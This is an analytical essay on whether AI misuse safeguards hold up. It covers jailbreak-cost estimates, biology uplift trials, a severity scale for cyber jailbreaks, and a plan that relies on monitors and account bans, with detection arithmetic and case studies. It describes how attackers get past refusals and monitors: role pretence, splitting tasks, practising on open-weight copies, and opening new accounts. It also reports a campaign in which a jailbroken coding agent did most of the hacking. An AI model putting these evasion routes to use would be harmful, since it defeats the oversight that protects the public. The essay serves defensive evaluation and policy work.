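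The bound also depends on how many variants the testers tried. If they had tried 10,000 without success, the same calculation would have given about $142,000 for the same models. The bound also can't rank the models that passed. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both have a figure of more than $14,200 for biology because the random search found no universal jailbreaks for either model in that domain. These figures alone don't show whether Claude Fable 5 protects biological information better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

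Scoring errors make the biology results even harder to interpret. An AI judge marked each answer as a success or failure, and FAR.AI's staff compared its verdicts with their own on 600 answers. The judge counted only 2% of failed jailbreaks as successes, but it missed 24% of successful ones overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every variant, even a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% on average and would reach the required 75% less than a tenth of the time.

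The misses can't be spread that evenly, since ten biology jailbreaks reached the threshold on Grok 4.3, but some universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. This is less of a concern for the strongest models. The staff checked 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are closely related to the models that passed, and found no successful jailbreaks that the judge had missed.

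### Attacks that adapt to the target

The $14,200 figure covers only fixed attacks, which is its most important limitation. FAR.AI wrote its variants in advance and ran them unchanged, including the follow-up messages that some contained. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly query a model and use its responses to improve the attack, because running a separate search against each model would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

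FAR.AI ran all 1,500 variants against GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, yet AISI's expert had needed only six hours to find one for cyber misuse. These results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI had updated the safeguards after AISI's attack and FAR.AI may have tested stronger ones. For six hours' work to cost $14,200, an expert would have to charge almost $2,400 an hour, which suggests that a skilled person working on one model could find a jailbreak for much less than FAR.AI's price.

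Developers can search on a much larger scale. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Even at an assumed price of $1 an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's bound. The search found universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI improved its safeguards to cover them. FAR.AI tried and failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol after this work, possibly because OpenAI had already found and blocked the cheaper methods. An attacker with a similar budget might find others, but few would have that much computing power or be able to send so many harmful requests without attracting attention.

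### Do averages predict effort?

FAR.AI also sent each of its 360 requests to the models ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never complied, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied with one request, and Grok 4.5 complied with 15. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both refused 99.7% of the requests all ten times, but they differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for one, while nearly half of the expert's variants were universal against the other.

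The share of direct requests that a filter blocks before the model starts to answer also isn't a reliable guide to how hard safeguards are to break. The table gives this share for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over FAR.AI's two sets of requests, along with the cost to an attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
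|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% | Over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Both companies evidently put a strong filter on biology, and the random search found no biology jailbreaks. The filters make it more likely that this result reflects real protection and not just jailbreaks that the judge missed. Partial blocking seems to have achieved much less. Grok 4.5 blocked 39% of direct chemical requests, more than in any domain except biology, but chemical jailbreaks were the easiest to find. An attacker needs only one wording that the filter doesn't recognise, and blocking two-fifths of plainly worded requests may do little to stop them from finding it.

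Average success rates under attack are more informative than refusals of direct requests. Timm and colleagues compared the average success of the random variants with that of the expert's variants against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of the five domains. Across the ten combinations of model and domain, the Spearman rank correlation between the two was 0.93, where 1 means exactly the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The expert did better mainly where random search had already done well.

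A cheap automated test can identify the domains that most need work, which helps a developer with a limited budget. This is also some evidence that average success rates are useful. A company that found a high average success rate for jailbreaks in the chemical domain could reasonably expect a more skilled attacker to succeed there too.

But the correlation covers only the order of the weak points, not how weak they are. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of variants that were universal jailbreaks rose from 2% in the random search to 46% with expert guidance, and nothing in the random average suggested so large an increase. Ten combinations are also a small sample, and because they come from only two models, part of the agreement may reflect that Grok 4.5 was easier to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

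The two searches were also fairly similar. The expert chose from the same 67 components that the random search used, so both would miss a weakness that none of the components could exploit. An attacker who invents something new, as AISI's experts did to break the later of their two systems, might find an entirely different set of weaknesses. The correlation is no help in judging whether a determined attacker could break the best-defended models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because Timm and colleagues calculated it only for the two models that broke.

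### Which safeguards were switched on

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presents these figures as evidence of better training in the model itself, whereas FAR.AI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's ordinary service, with its classifiers in place. The tests used different attacks, so they aren't directly comparable, but a system can evidently withstand 1,500 jailbreaks even when its underlying model fails to refuse 41% of requests in another set.

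GPT-6.2 Astra, whose early version rarely refused screening-evasion requests with its classifiers off, shows how much each layer can contribute. Before the model's release in November 2026, SecureBio asked several versions for help in getting dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
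| Biological classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| Biological classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

These were direct requests without jailbreaks, so the percentages don't measure how much effort an attacker would need. They do show how much protection would remain if an attacker got past the classifiers. The early version of the model refused only about one request in 50, so almost none would have remained. With the updated version, the attacker would still have had to overcome the model's own refusals.

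The underlying model could give real help. The version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the task, slightly below the 72.8% SecureBio recorded for the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra.

The 2.1% figure depends partly on how responses were scored. In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. That reduces the immediate danger, but SecureBio warns that a user could apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence. Counting each substitution as a refusal would have raised the figure.

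The weakness was also new, since earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in this test with their classifiers off. OpenAI therefore could not safely assume that a new model would keep its predecessor's refusals. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received the updated versions on 6 November, 11 days before the public release. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals important even when the classifiers work perfectly, partly because OpenAI may switch the classifiers off for trusted customers.

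## Is one successful jailbreak enough for a catastrophe?

Whether one success is enough depends partly on what counts as a success. The word can mean a single harmful answer, a technique that keeps producing harmful answers, or a completed attack. Calculations of how repeated attempts raise the chance of success apply to answers and techniques, but a catastrophe requires a completed attack.

### From an answer to an attack

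Most published percentages count harmful answers. An answer judged to be a successful jailbreak may cover only one of dozens of steps in a procedure, or a step that wasn't holding the attacker back. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to set out possible cyberattacks stage by stage and look for the bottlenecks, where an attacker would need AI help or gain a lot from it. Help with any other stage may break the developer's rules without making an attack much more likely.

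A universal jailbreak is far more useful than a single answer because, as Davies points out, it lets a user complete harmful processes that take many exchanges with the model. Someone who has one can also build it into a product for people who don't know how to jailbreak a model themselves. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

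Even a perfect jailbreak only gets the attacker advice, and some of it may be wrong. If a plan depends on 20 pieces of advice and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. An expert would catch many of the mistakes, but a novice might follow them all. At 99% accuracy per piece, the chance rises to 82%, so a small gain in accuracy could matter a great deal to a novice. People can also repeat a failed experiment, which improves their odds if they can work out which step went wrong.

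For a biological weapon, the attacker would also need equipment, materials, practical skill and a way to carry out the attack, and would have to avoid alarming suppliers, neighbours or the police.

### Novices at the computer and in the laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI models help beginners with biology, one at the computer and the other in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks that could all be done on a computer. The models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

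The laboratory study was a randomised trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend a four-hour session every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to showing what a novice with a reliable jailbreak could do.

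The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
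|---|---|---|
| Computer: virology test, average score | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Computer: human pathogen test, average score | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Computer: designing DNA fragments, average score | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Laboratory: share who grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Laboratory: share who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference in the last row is one person, since five people without AI models finished the core tasks and four with them did. The models seemed to help people get part of the way. Participants who had them successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

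The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of success.

The participants' experience also shows why one answer would rarely be enough for a novice. Those with AI models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the trial, and 95% of them still didn't finish. Many of their questions were presumably ordinary enough for a model with all its safeguards on to answer. An attacker might therefore need a jailbreak for only some questions, but would need it to keep working for weeks.

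Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong chemicals. Participants who used them asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell looks like or how to hold a pipette. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

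This reassuring result is an average, so the critics' objection to average refusal rates applies to it too. Nine of the 153 participants, or about 6%, completed all the core tasks. If 1,000 similar people tried, around 60 might succeed, and the trial can't show how much a model would help the most talented of them. However, a real attacker would have a harder job than the participants did. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to join the steps into a complete project.

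### How far the results apply to current models

The Active Site trial tested models that are now well over a year old. A researcher who helped run it, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), notes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial. The researcher recommends a new trial about every six months, because a company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work.

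Newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' conversations to find out what had gone wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them. A 2026 model recommended the correct ones. Incorrect advice therefore held the novices back as well as a lack of hands-on skill, and better models could remove that part of the obstacle even if novices' hands-on skill stayed the same.

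Researchers call that hands-on skill tacit knowledge, and they disagree about how much protection it gives. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so relying on attackers' inexperience would be unwise. The trial gives their argument some support. More than half of the novices without AI models learned to grow human cells, which many experts had thought required a mentor to learn. But almost no one managed to assemble DNA or produce the virus, which suggests that some steps are still a serious barrier.

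Current models also have trouble with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through many steps by themselves. The agents were given the records from 20 points in real research projects and asked to choose the next experiment. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which came from the laboratories' actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step. Adding a one-sentence hint showed that the models had the necessary knowledge. A skilled user could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't.

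Forecasters expect slow progress. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. Before the results came out, the median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI models would complete the core tasks. After learning that only 5% had, they predicted 7% for a repeat with 2026 models and 11% for one in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low if bad advice was a main cause of failure, as the analysis of the conversations suggests.

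The survey by Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it roughly doubled, to 0.7%, when respondents imagined a new trial in which AI models raised novices' success rate in the laboratory fivefold, from 5% to 25%. Respondents may have thought that other steps would still stop most attackers, but the estimate also includes accidental releases, which have little to do with novices.

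We can't infer much about skilled attackers from any of this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that the size of the uplift may depend on what users already know. METR's author expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

Some of the people who misuse models already have scientific training. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which its models might have supported the development of biological weapons. Two involved researchers who wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not conclude that Claude was making an attack imminent, but it linked such research to state actors who routinely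 get around its access controls. A correct answer to one hard question could help people like these more than two months of tutoring would help a beginner.

### Slow threats and fast ones

A novice trying to make a biological weapon is a slow threat. The work takes months and constantly raises new questions, so the attacker needs a jailbreak that keeps working, and the developer has many chances to notice the misuse. In a fast threat, a few answers or one automated run could cause the damage or supply the last thing the attacker lacks.

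The clearest fast threats are in cybersecurity. Someone might use a jailbroken model to find an unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of computers. If the model finds one, that person will still know about it even if their account is banned the next day. An agent could also write the attack code in the same run.

Attackers can also recognise mistakes more easily in software. A hacker can often test attack code on a private computer, find out within seconds whether it works, and ask the model to try again if it doesn't. The novices in the laboratory sometimes waited days to learn that an experiment had failed, and still might not know why. A model's wrong answers therefore offer much less protection against a cyberattack than against a biological one.

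A fast attack still isn't necessarily a catastrophe. A software flaw gives an attacker a way in, but to cause mass casualties they would also have to find a target such as a power network or a hospital system, get control of something important and keep it long enough to do harm. The owners may be able to disconnect the system, switch to manual control or install a fix. These obstacles are significant, but an attacker might get past them in hours.

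Biological threats may also develop faster as agents take over more of the digital work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can do some biological design work independently, and warns that experts could use them to test far more designs. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents match or exceed human experts on tasks that require both biology and programming. In one laboratory test, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a robot that assembled DNA. A group with a laboratory and trained staff might need a model only for a digital step like this, which could take a single session.

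The one-success argument is therefore strongest when a model can quickly supply the only thing the attacker lacks, and the attacker can check that it works. Fast cyberattacks fit this description best, and a skilled biology group missing only one design may fit it too. A lone novice with no laboratory fits it much less well, though improving models are likely to narrow the gap.

### Anthropic's severity scale

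Counting jailbreaks isn't very informative if they differ this much in what they make possible. At the start of July 2026, after a dispute over one jailbreak had taken Claude Fable 5 offline, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for grading them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, explained that the scale was meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks when users get around a model's restrictions. It covers only cybersecurity, and assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

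| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One technique that works on many of them |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack | The model does most of the work |
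| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | It is already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain, also called uplift, concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using AI models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Output that is often wrong lowers the capability gain score, because the attacker then needs expert judgement to pick out what works. Breadth matters partly because an attack with several steps needs a jailbreak that works on all of them.

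Assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, but doesn't give an exact multiple. If the multiple were four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one. Adding the scores makes sense on an exponential scale, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

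Assessors can raise the resulting level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon; or combining it with other known jailbreaks makes it much worse.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over a huge number of systems. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to discover the flaw, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it.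 If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak is therefore rated CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing.

An ordinary attack success rate would count each case as one break. A rating can also go out of date, because a serious jailbreak becomes less serious as public tools catch up.

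The formula handles some fast threats poorly. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if half the world uses the vulnerable software. Anthropic allows for this by letting assessors raise the level for a single severe output, so in the case that best fits the one-success argument, the rating may depend more on the assessors' judgement than on the formula. The four axes also leave out the chance that the developer would notice the attacker in time. A CJS level therefore measures how dangerous a jailbreak could be and can't be read as the probability of an attack.

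### Who grades the jailbreaks?

The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A shared system could be useful to the Forum's members. They have all published safety frameworks that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that it can be hard to decide where to set the thresholds.

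Ferreira compares the Forum's proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in two decades of such systems. One of them, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw, which CVSS severity scores don't measure. Jailbreak ratings may need a similar estimate alongside them.

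A more basic objection is that the companies drafting these scales also make the models. A developer has an interest in a low rating when a high one could force it to withdraw a product. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe the problems are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act at all.

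Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level prevents a developer from adding up the scores and then arguing for a lower result, but the developer could still give low scores to begin with. Capability gain is especially sensitive because a score of zero ends the assessment, and the score depends on what other tools can do. Outsiders may find the score hard to check if the developer doesn't publish the jailbreak or the model's output.

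Independent assessors could run the comparison. A few days before Anthropic published its scale, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, proposed giving the job to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from different companies, judge its severity and decide when it was safe to publish the details. That would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but the NSA conducts its own hacking operations and might have reasons to keep a useful technique secret.

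## Can monitoring and account bans stop those whom refusals miss?

An attacker who needs a jailbreak to keep working for weeks, as most novices probably would, also has to go unnoticed for that long. Refusals have to hold on every attempt, but a monitor may need to catch the attacker only once. If the developer can then keep that person out, needing many attempts becomes a disadvantage for the attacker.

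### A plan that assumes jailbreaks will work

Aidan O'Gara argued that AI safety researchers should put more work into adversarial robustness, which means making a system behave properly even when someone is looking for inputs that make it fail. O'Gara wrote that models might soon be able to help with bioterrorism, and that a decade of research had not found a way to make them refuse reliably. Using a second AI system to watch the first wouldn't solve the problem, in O'Gara's view, because an attacker could fool that one too. O'Gara cited ten published methods for detecting attacks, all of which researchers had defeated.

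Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed with most of this but thought that developers could prevent catastrophic misuse even if their models stayed easy to jailbreak. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which Greenblatt published in January 2024, proposes these steps for biology:

1. Remove the most relevant biology from the main model's training data, and check that the model knows little about it.
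2. Offer a second model that does know biology through a separate endpoint, or point of access, at perhaps five times the price, so that people use it only when they need it.
3. Ask for a passport or similar proof before giving anyone access. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks make it harder to open a second account and easier to prosecute someone.
4. Run several different AI monitors over the questions and answers, looking for bioterrorism and for attempts to jailbreak the model.
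5. Have experts review the queries that the monitors rate most suspicious, along with a random sample of the rest.
6. Permanently ban anyone the reviewers find misusing or trying to jailbreak the model, and refer suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

The biology model would also refuse dangerous requests, but Greenblatt didn't consider this essential and thought refusals as robust as GPT-4's or Claude 2's would be enough.

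The monitors would deliberately differ, so that a prompt that got past one would be less likely to get past the rest. One might read only the question, another only the answer, and a third a paraphrase. They would also flag requests silently, so an attacker would learn nothing until the ban arrived and couldn't improve the attack by trial and error. A classifier that blocks requests, by contrast, shows the attacker which wordings fail. Greenblatt also considered blocking moderately suspicious queries outright, but acknowledged that this would give attackers some of that feedback.

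### O'Gara's reply

O'Gara liked the plan but replied in the comments that it still depended on automated monitors. If they were easy to fool, the plan would work less well or cost more, because people would have to do more of the reading. O'Gara calculated the cost of having people read every query from a user on a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription. At 300 queries a month and 15 seconds per query, reading one user's queries would take 75 minutes a month, which would cost $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15. An AI filter that could reliably discard 99% of queries as safe would cut that cost by 99%, but attacks on such filters often worked half the time or even every time.

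Greenblatt answered that those attackers had probably been able to keep testing their methods against the filter, which the plan was designed to prevent. The monitors also wouldn't need to be very good, because each attacker would have to get past them many times.

O'Gara accepted that the models of the time could probably meet the standard Greenblatt needed, and that nobody had publicly tested a defence that included bans. But attackers had done well against models with several layers of defence, and O'Gara worried that images would give them new ways past the monitors. Greenblatt thought some monitors could ignore images and read the model's answer. By the end, they disagreed more about how long weak monitors would be good enough than about whether monitoring could work.

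### The arithmetic of catching someone once

Suppose an attack needs 100 dangerous queries and the monitors flag each one independently with a probability of 5%. The chance that they flag none of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so monitors that miss 19 out of 20 dangerous queries still catch about 99.4% of such attackers. The same formula makes a jailbreak almost certain after enough attempts, but here the attacker has to evade detection every time.

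Like that formula, it assumes that the attempts are independent. An attacker might instead find a technique, perhaps disguising every query in the same way, that has a 30% chance of hiding all 100 queries from the monitors. If the technique fails, the monitors perform as before, so the overall chance of detection is 70% of 99.4%, or about 70%.

| Dangerous queries needed | Chance of at least one flag if queries are independent | Chance with a 30% risk that the monitors are blind |
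|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 28% |
| 30 | 79% | 55% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 70% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 70% |

The 30% figure is invented, but the universal jailbreak found in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge showed that the problem is real. Using several monitors helps if their weaknesses are unrelated. Three monitors that each had an independent 30% chance of being blind would all be blind only 2.7% of the time. But monitors built from similar models may well share weaknesses, and an attacker can look for these without alerting the developer by practicing on a copy of the system built from open-weight models. Greenblatt would let red teams practice this way, and would trust the plan only if the teams had a very high chance of being caught within about 50 varied queries.

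The risk also grows with the number of attackers. Even with detection at 99.4%, the chance that at least one of 200 attackers would get through is about 70%. Greenblatt proposes a rule that the developer must close the service or make it much more reliable once the FBI has more than three open investigations into its users. If the attackers came one after another, the chance that one would get through before the fourth investigation would be only about 2%. If each attacker also had a 30% chance of preventing the monitors from detecting them, that chance would rise to about 77%. If they all started at once, the rule might take effect too late to help.

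The calculation is most sensitive to how many dangerous queries an attack needs. Greenblatt assumed at least hundreds, and said a potential crux was whether 1 to 30 would be enough. In the Active Site laboratory trial, novices sent about 850 prompts each and mostly still failed, which supports the higher number for novices. Even if only a tenth of those prompts each had a 5% chance of raising a flag, the monitors would catch 99% of such people. A skilled group missing a single design might need only ten queries, and at that rate would escape detection more often than not. Another commenter made a similar point about future models that surpass human experts at designing toxins or viruses. Greenblatt found this scary, but hoped that a person could screen every request to such a specialised tool.

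### Who reads the flags?

The 5% figure assumes that people can review the most suspicious 0.1% of all queries. On a service that handles ten million queries a day, that means 10,000 daily reviews. At five minutes each, they would take about 100 full-time reviewers.

Almost everything the reviewers read would be harmless. If 100 of the day's ten million queries were dangerous, the monitors would flag about five of them, and the reviewers would see roughly 2,000 innocent queries for every dangerous one. They would have to stay alert to recognise it. If they recognised only half of the dangerous queries they saw, the catch rate would fall to 2.5% per query, and the chance of catching someone who sent 100 queries would fall from 99.4% to 92%.

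The separate biology service would make this manageable, because 100,000 queries a day would need only 100 reviews. Greenblatt saw no way to separate cybersecurity, because any good general model would be able to hack, and suggested that people might review only 0.01% of queries on the main service.

### Attacks that outrun the reviewers

If each dangerous query has a 5% chance of being flagged, the first flag comes after 20 such queries on average. Participants in the Active Site trial sent about 23 prompts a day, so a reviewer who took a day to read a flag would usually still have time to stop someone working at that pace. If the attacker could send 60 queries before the review was finished, only flags on the first 40 would come early enough, and the chance of stopping the attack would fall to 87%. Greenblatt suggested pausing suspicious accounts while they wait for review.

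An automated attacker can send 100 queries in under a minute. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The human operators picked the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and its operator spent two to ten minutes checking the results.

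The operators had got past Claude's refusals by posing as security-firm employees running legitimate tests and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. According to Anthropic, the activity eventually triggered detection because it was sustained. Monitoring therefore caught attackers whom refusals had missed, much as Greenblatt expected.

Monitoring caught the group only after it had broken into a handful of the targets. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, while the group could send several requests per second. There were also signs that the group had handed its access to some victims' systems to other teams, and banning a Claude account doesn't remove that access. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so we can't tell how long it ran unnoticed. We also can't credit the bans with saving the other targets,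 since some probably had good defences, and Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work.

Greenblatt had expected cybercrime to be easier to control than bioterrorism, because AI would mainly make hacking cheaper and doing $100 million of damage might take 100,000 queries. Monitors would have many chances to detect an attack that large, but agents can get through that many queries quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a review the next morning would have been too late.

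Slower projects gave Anthropic more time, though it didn't always act early. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. But before Anthropic banned the group, it had built simulation tools that run without Claude. It had also test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed.

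In another case, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. If each message had a 5% chance of being flagged, the first flag would have come within a day or two, so either most of the messages didn't look dangerous or the flags led to no immediate action. Anthropic's classifiers had at least limited the researcher to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that those models gave mostly clerical help.

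### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and after a human review, OpenAI banned the user for breaking its rules. On 10 February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself (Associated Press, 2026).

OpenAI had considered telling the police, but its reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral, according to a letter from its vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI also had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it found the attacker's second account only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the first account under its current rules, which cover users who may be dangerous even if they have not discussed a target, a method and a time with a chatbot.

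The parts of Greenblatt's plan that people tend to worry about worked here. The system flagged the right account, a person reviewed it and OpenAI acted. But the ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT, and for the next eight months nobody outside the company who might have intervened knew about the flag. We can't know whether a police visit would have prevented the attack. We also can't learn anything about jailbreaks from this case, since the question was what to do about a user OpenAI had already identified.

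People disagree about how OpenAI decided not to alert the authorities. About a dozen employees debated whether to do so, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes lawsuits filed in September 2026, which allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety (MobileSyrup, 2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the number of claims at 37. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has also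 sued over the failure to notify the authorities.

CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, objects that companies decide for themselves whether to report a user and face no enforceable consequences when they decide wrongly. A lower reporting threshold would have led OpenAI to report this attacker, but it would also send the police to people who were only venting or writing fiction. To judge the old threshold fairly, we would need to know how many similar users OpenAI had banned without reporting them, and how many of those users later hurt someone.

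### Banning a person or banning an account

The 99.4% figure holds only if the first ban ends the attack. If the attacker can open a new account after every ban, monitoring makes the attack more expensive but doesn't stop it. The monitors will flag about five of the 100 queries, so the added cost will be about five replacement accounts. Spreading the work across accounts also makes each query harder to recognise, because a monitor that checks an account's history has access to only part of the project.

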